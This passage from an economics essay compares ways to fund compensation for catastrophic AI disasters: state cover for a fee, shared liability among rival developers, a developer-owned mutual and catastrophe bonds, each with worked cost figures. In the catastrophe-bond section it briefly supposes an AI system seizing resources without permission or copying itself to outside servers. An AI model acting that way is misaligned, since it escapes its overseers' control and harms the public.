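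Competing countries would also be tempted to undercut each other's fees. If the United States charged $49 billion for a training run and another country charged nothing, developers would threaten to move. A formula written into law would be harder to weaken than an agency's yearly decision, but legislators could still change it. A government could probably set a rough fee, but it would probably be too low. Even a fee of one tenth of the right amount would make the developer behave as though it had over $1 trillion at stake, if the fee depended on how much care the developer took.

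The state might also struggle to pay. A $10 trillion loss is about a third of annual US output and roughly equal to the direct health-related cost of COVID-19 in the United States, according to figures that Trout and colleagues use. The government could borrow much of the money, but future taxpayers, many of them victims of the disaster, would have to repay it.

Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have asked the US government for a liability backstop. A free backstop would compensate victims without making the developer any more careful. In the example, the developer would still lose $200 billion in a disaster, so it would still accept a 0.5% risk, and the expected cost of $49 billion would move from victims to taxpayers. If the government stepped in before the developer had used up its own assets, the developer would lose less in a disaster and would spend less on safety.

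After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a backstop for terrorism insurance. It brought private insurers back into the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it led to moral hazard. They view the nuclear scheme, which has earned the government a modest profit, more favourably. But the profit doesn't show that the fees were high enough, because even a badly underpriced policy makes money until a disaster happens.

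### Making rival developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a disaster costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

If five developers each had $200 billion of recoverable assets, victims of the $10 trillion disaster could collect up to $1 trillion, or a tenth of their losses. They would collect less if the disaster turned customers and governments against AI in general. If the four developers that didn't cause it lost half of their recoverable assets, the total would fall to $600 billion, or 6%.

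Shared liability doesn't directly change what the responsible developer can lose, which is still $200 billion, but it gives that developer's rivals a reason to watch it. Suppose a developer could halve its risk of causing the disaster, from 0.5% to 0.25%, by spending another $690 million. This would reduce its own expected losses by only $500 million, so it wouldn't spend the money. Under shared liability, it would also save each of the four rivals $500 million. No single rival would pay the whole $690 million, but any two could split it and each save more than they paid.

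If all five could bargain freely and check one another's work, each would behave as though it had $1 trillion at stake, and the risk from each would fall to 0.1%. Friedman expects them to share safety techniques, agree on minimum practices and hire outside auditors.

Real developers would find this bargaining difficult. A rival can't easily tell whether a company has skipped a test, and a company won't want competitors reading its training records. The firms might also use safety meetings to agree on prices or release dates, or to keep out newcomers. They would have reason to fear a start-up with $5 billion, because they would pay for nearly all of any disaster it caused. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under competition law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption would make it harder for regulators to stop the other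 kinds of cooperation.

Shared liability could lead rivals to help hide a developer's mistakes. If victims of a $1 trillion disaster sued and won, all five companies would lose money. A competitor that knew the developer had ignored warnings would have a strong financial reason not to testify.

The rule may also seem unfair, since a careful company could go bankrupt because of a reckless one. Friedman's formula gives careful companies some protection by charging them less, provided the industry can afford the damages. After a $600 billion disaster, the responsible developer would pay $200 billion and its four rivals would share the other $400 billion. If one rival was rated half as risky as each of the other three, it would pay about $57 billion and the others about $114 billion each. But after a $10 trillion disaster, all four would lose everything, however safe they were. A limit on each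 rival's contribution, like the one for nuclear reactors, would protect careful companies but leave less for victims. With a limit of $50 billion each, victims would collect $400 billion in total.

Friedman would normally make the rivals pay only after the responsible developer had used up its own money, so that it couldn't pass on losses it was able to bear. He allows exceptions, for example if the developer is close to an important safety discovery, though developers would surely all claim to be. He also points out that shared liability does little if courts rarely hold the original developer liable. Under the earlier assumptions about negligence, rivals would have to pay after 26% of misalignment disasters but only 15% of misuse disasters.

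### A mutual owned by the developers

Developers could also pool their money before a disaster. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would pay premiums, and the mutual would inspect its members, set safety standards and fund research. Any surplus would belong to the members, so they would all gain if one of them became safer.

Nuclear operators have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. In one case the institute told a company's board and the government regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI mutual with similar power could improve safety more than the size of its funds would suggest.

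It might be harder to build one for AI. Many American electricity companies served separate regions when they founded the institute, so they lost little by telling each other how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Trout suggests that they lend engineers to the mutual, which would give it expertise that ordinary insurers lack, but a developer may not want a rival's engineer inspecting its models.

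The mutual would also be small compared with a catastrophe. If five developers each paid $500 million a year and there were no claims for ten years, it would have $25 billion, ignoring interest and expenses, or 0.25% of the $10 trillion loss. It could charge careless members more, but it would only have a financial reason to prevent losses it had to pay for. The members might all prefer low premiums and lenient inspections, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Trout and colleagues recommend bringing in traditional insurers, which could resist this pressure, but they don't expect those insurers to supply most of the money.

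### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already take on hurricane and earthquake risk by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon, for risking that money. The company would use the money to pay for damage from a specified AI disaster and, unlike an insurer, could not promise to pay more than it held.

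The trigger is the event that releases the bond's money. A court award would be an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would be quicker, but it might happen without a catastrophe or fail to happen during one. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a certain total. Nobody would have to prove whose model was responsible, but developers would share the cost of each other's failures. The proposal suggests combining triggers, for example by setting the money aside after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

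A technical trigger works better for misalignment than for misuse. Investigators may be able to see that a system has copied itself to outside servers, but if a terrorist releases a virus, they may never learn whether he used a model, or which one.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and would want a coupon that covers that loss plus four to six times as much for taking on an unfamiliar risk, or 10% to 14% in total. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would score each developer's safety, and developers with better scores would pay less. A developer whose good score cut its rate from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year on $100 million of cover. That might pay for a few safety researchers, but it would not persuade a developer to spend $690 million on halving its risk.

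AI Frontiers estimates that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year, enough to support catastrophe bonds worth $350 million to $500 million, and that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.05% of the $10 trillion loss. The entire catastrophe bond market, which mostly covers natural disasters, is worth tens of billions of dollars, so it would pay for less than 1% of the loss even if every bond covered AI.

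Investors might also dislike losing money on these bonds just as their technology shares collapsed, though they could protect themselves by betting against those shares. AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might also mean that investors didn't understand the bonds. Trout and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to estimate the risk, which is expensive, and that developers know much more about it than investors do. Even in the cyber insurance market, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

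### How large a harm each design could cover

The table shows the largest loss that victims could recover in full if the developer is liable, counting the developer's own $200 billion and using the most generous figures from the examples above.

| Design | Largest loss covered | Obstacle after misuse | Obstacle after misalignment | Payment after extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance of $2 billion | $202 billion | The statute may leave out users' crimes | The statute may leave out a new kind of failure | None |
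| State cover for a fee | $10 trillion | Taxpayers may be unable to pay | Taxpayers may be unable to pay | None |
| Shared liability among five developers | $1 trillion | Victims have a 15% chance of winning under negligence | Victims have a 26% chance of winning under negligence | None |
| Industry mutual after ten years | $225 billion | Members may have excluded attacks | Members may have missed a hidden fault | None |
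| Catastrophe bonds | $205 billion | Nobody may know which model the attacker used | The trigger may not match the failure | None |

The developer could pay for the $2 billion and $200 billion harms itself, so these designs matter most for larger losses. Only the state could cover the $10 trillion disaster. The state may also be better than private insurers at pricing the risk of misuse, since it knows more about potential attackers. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of what models can do. To price the risk of misalignment, the state would depend more on what developers told it.

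None of the designs would pay anyone after human extinction. Private insurers and bond investors would have no reason to charge for that risk, since they would never have to pay a claim. Rival developers would have nothing more to lose from a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues hope that covering smaller disasters with similar causes would also reduce the risk of extinction, but hidden misalignment is as much of a problem for this approach as it is for near-miss damages.

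A state could still charge a developer a fee for the risk of extinction, because it would collect the money in advance. To set the fee, it would need to value extinction and estimate how likely the developer was to cause it. At the earlier figure of $114 quadrillion for the lives of everyone alive today, the fee would be $114 billion for a one-in-a-million risk and $114 million for a one-in-a-billion risk. A large developer could easily pay the smaller fee. Experts who can't agree whether the risk from AI as a whole is closer to 1% or 25% probably can't tell one in a million from one in a billion for a single training run.
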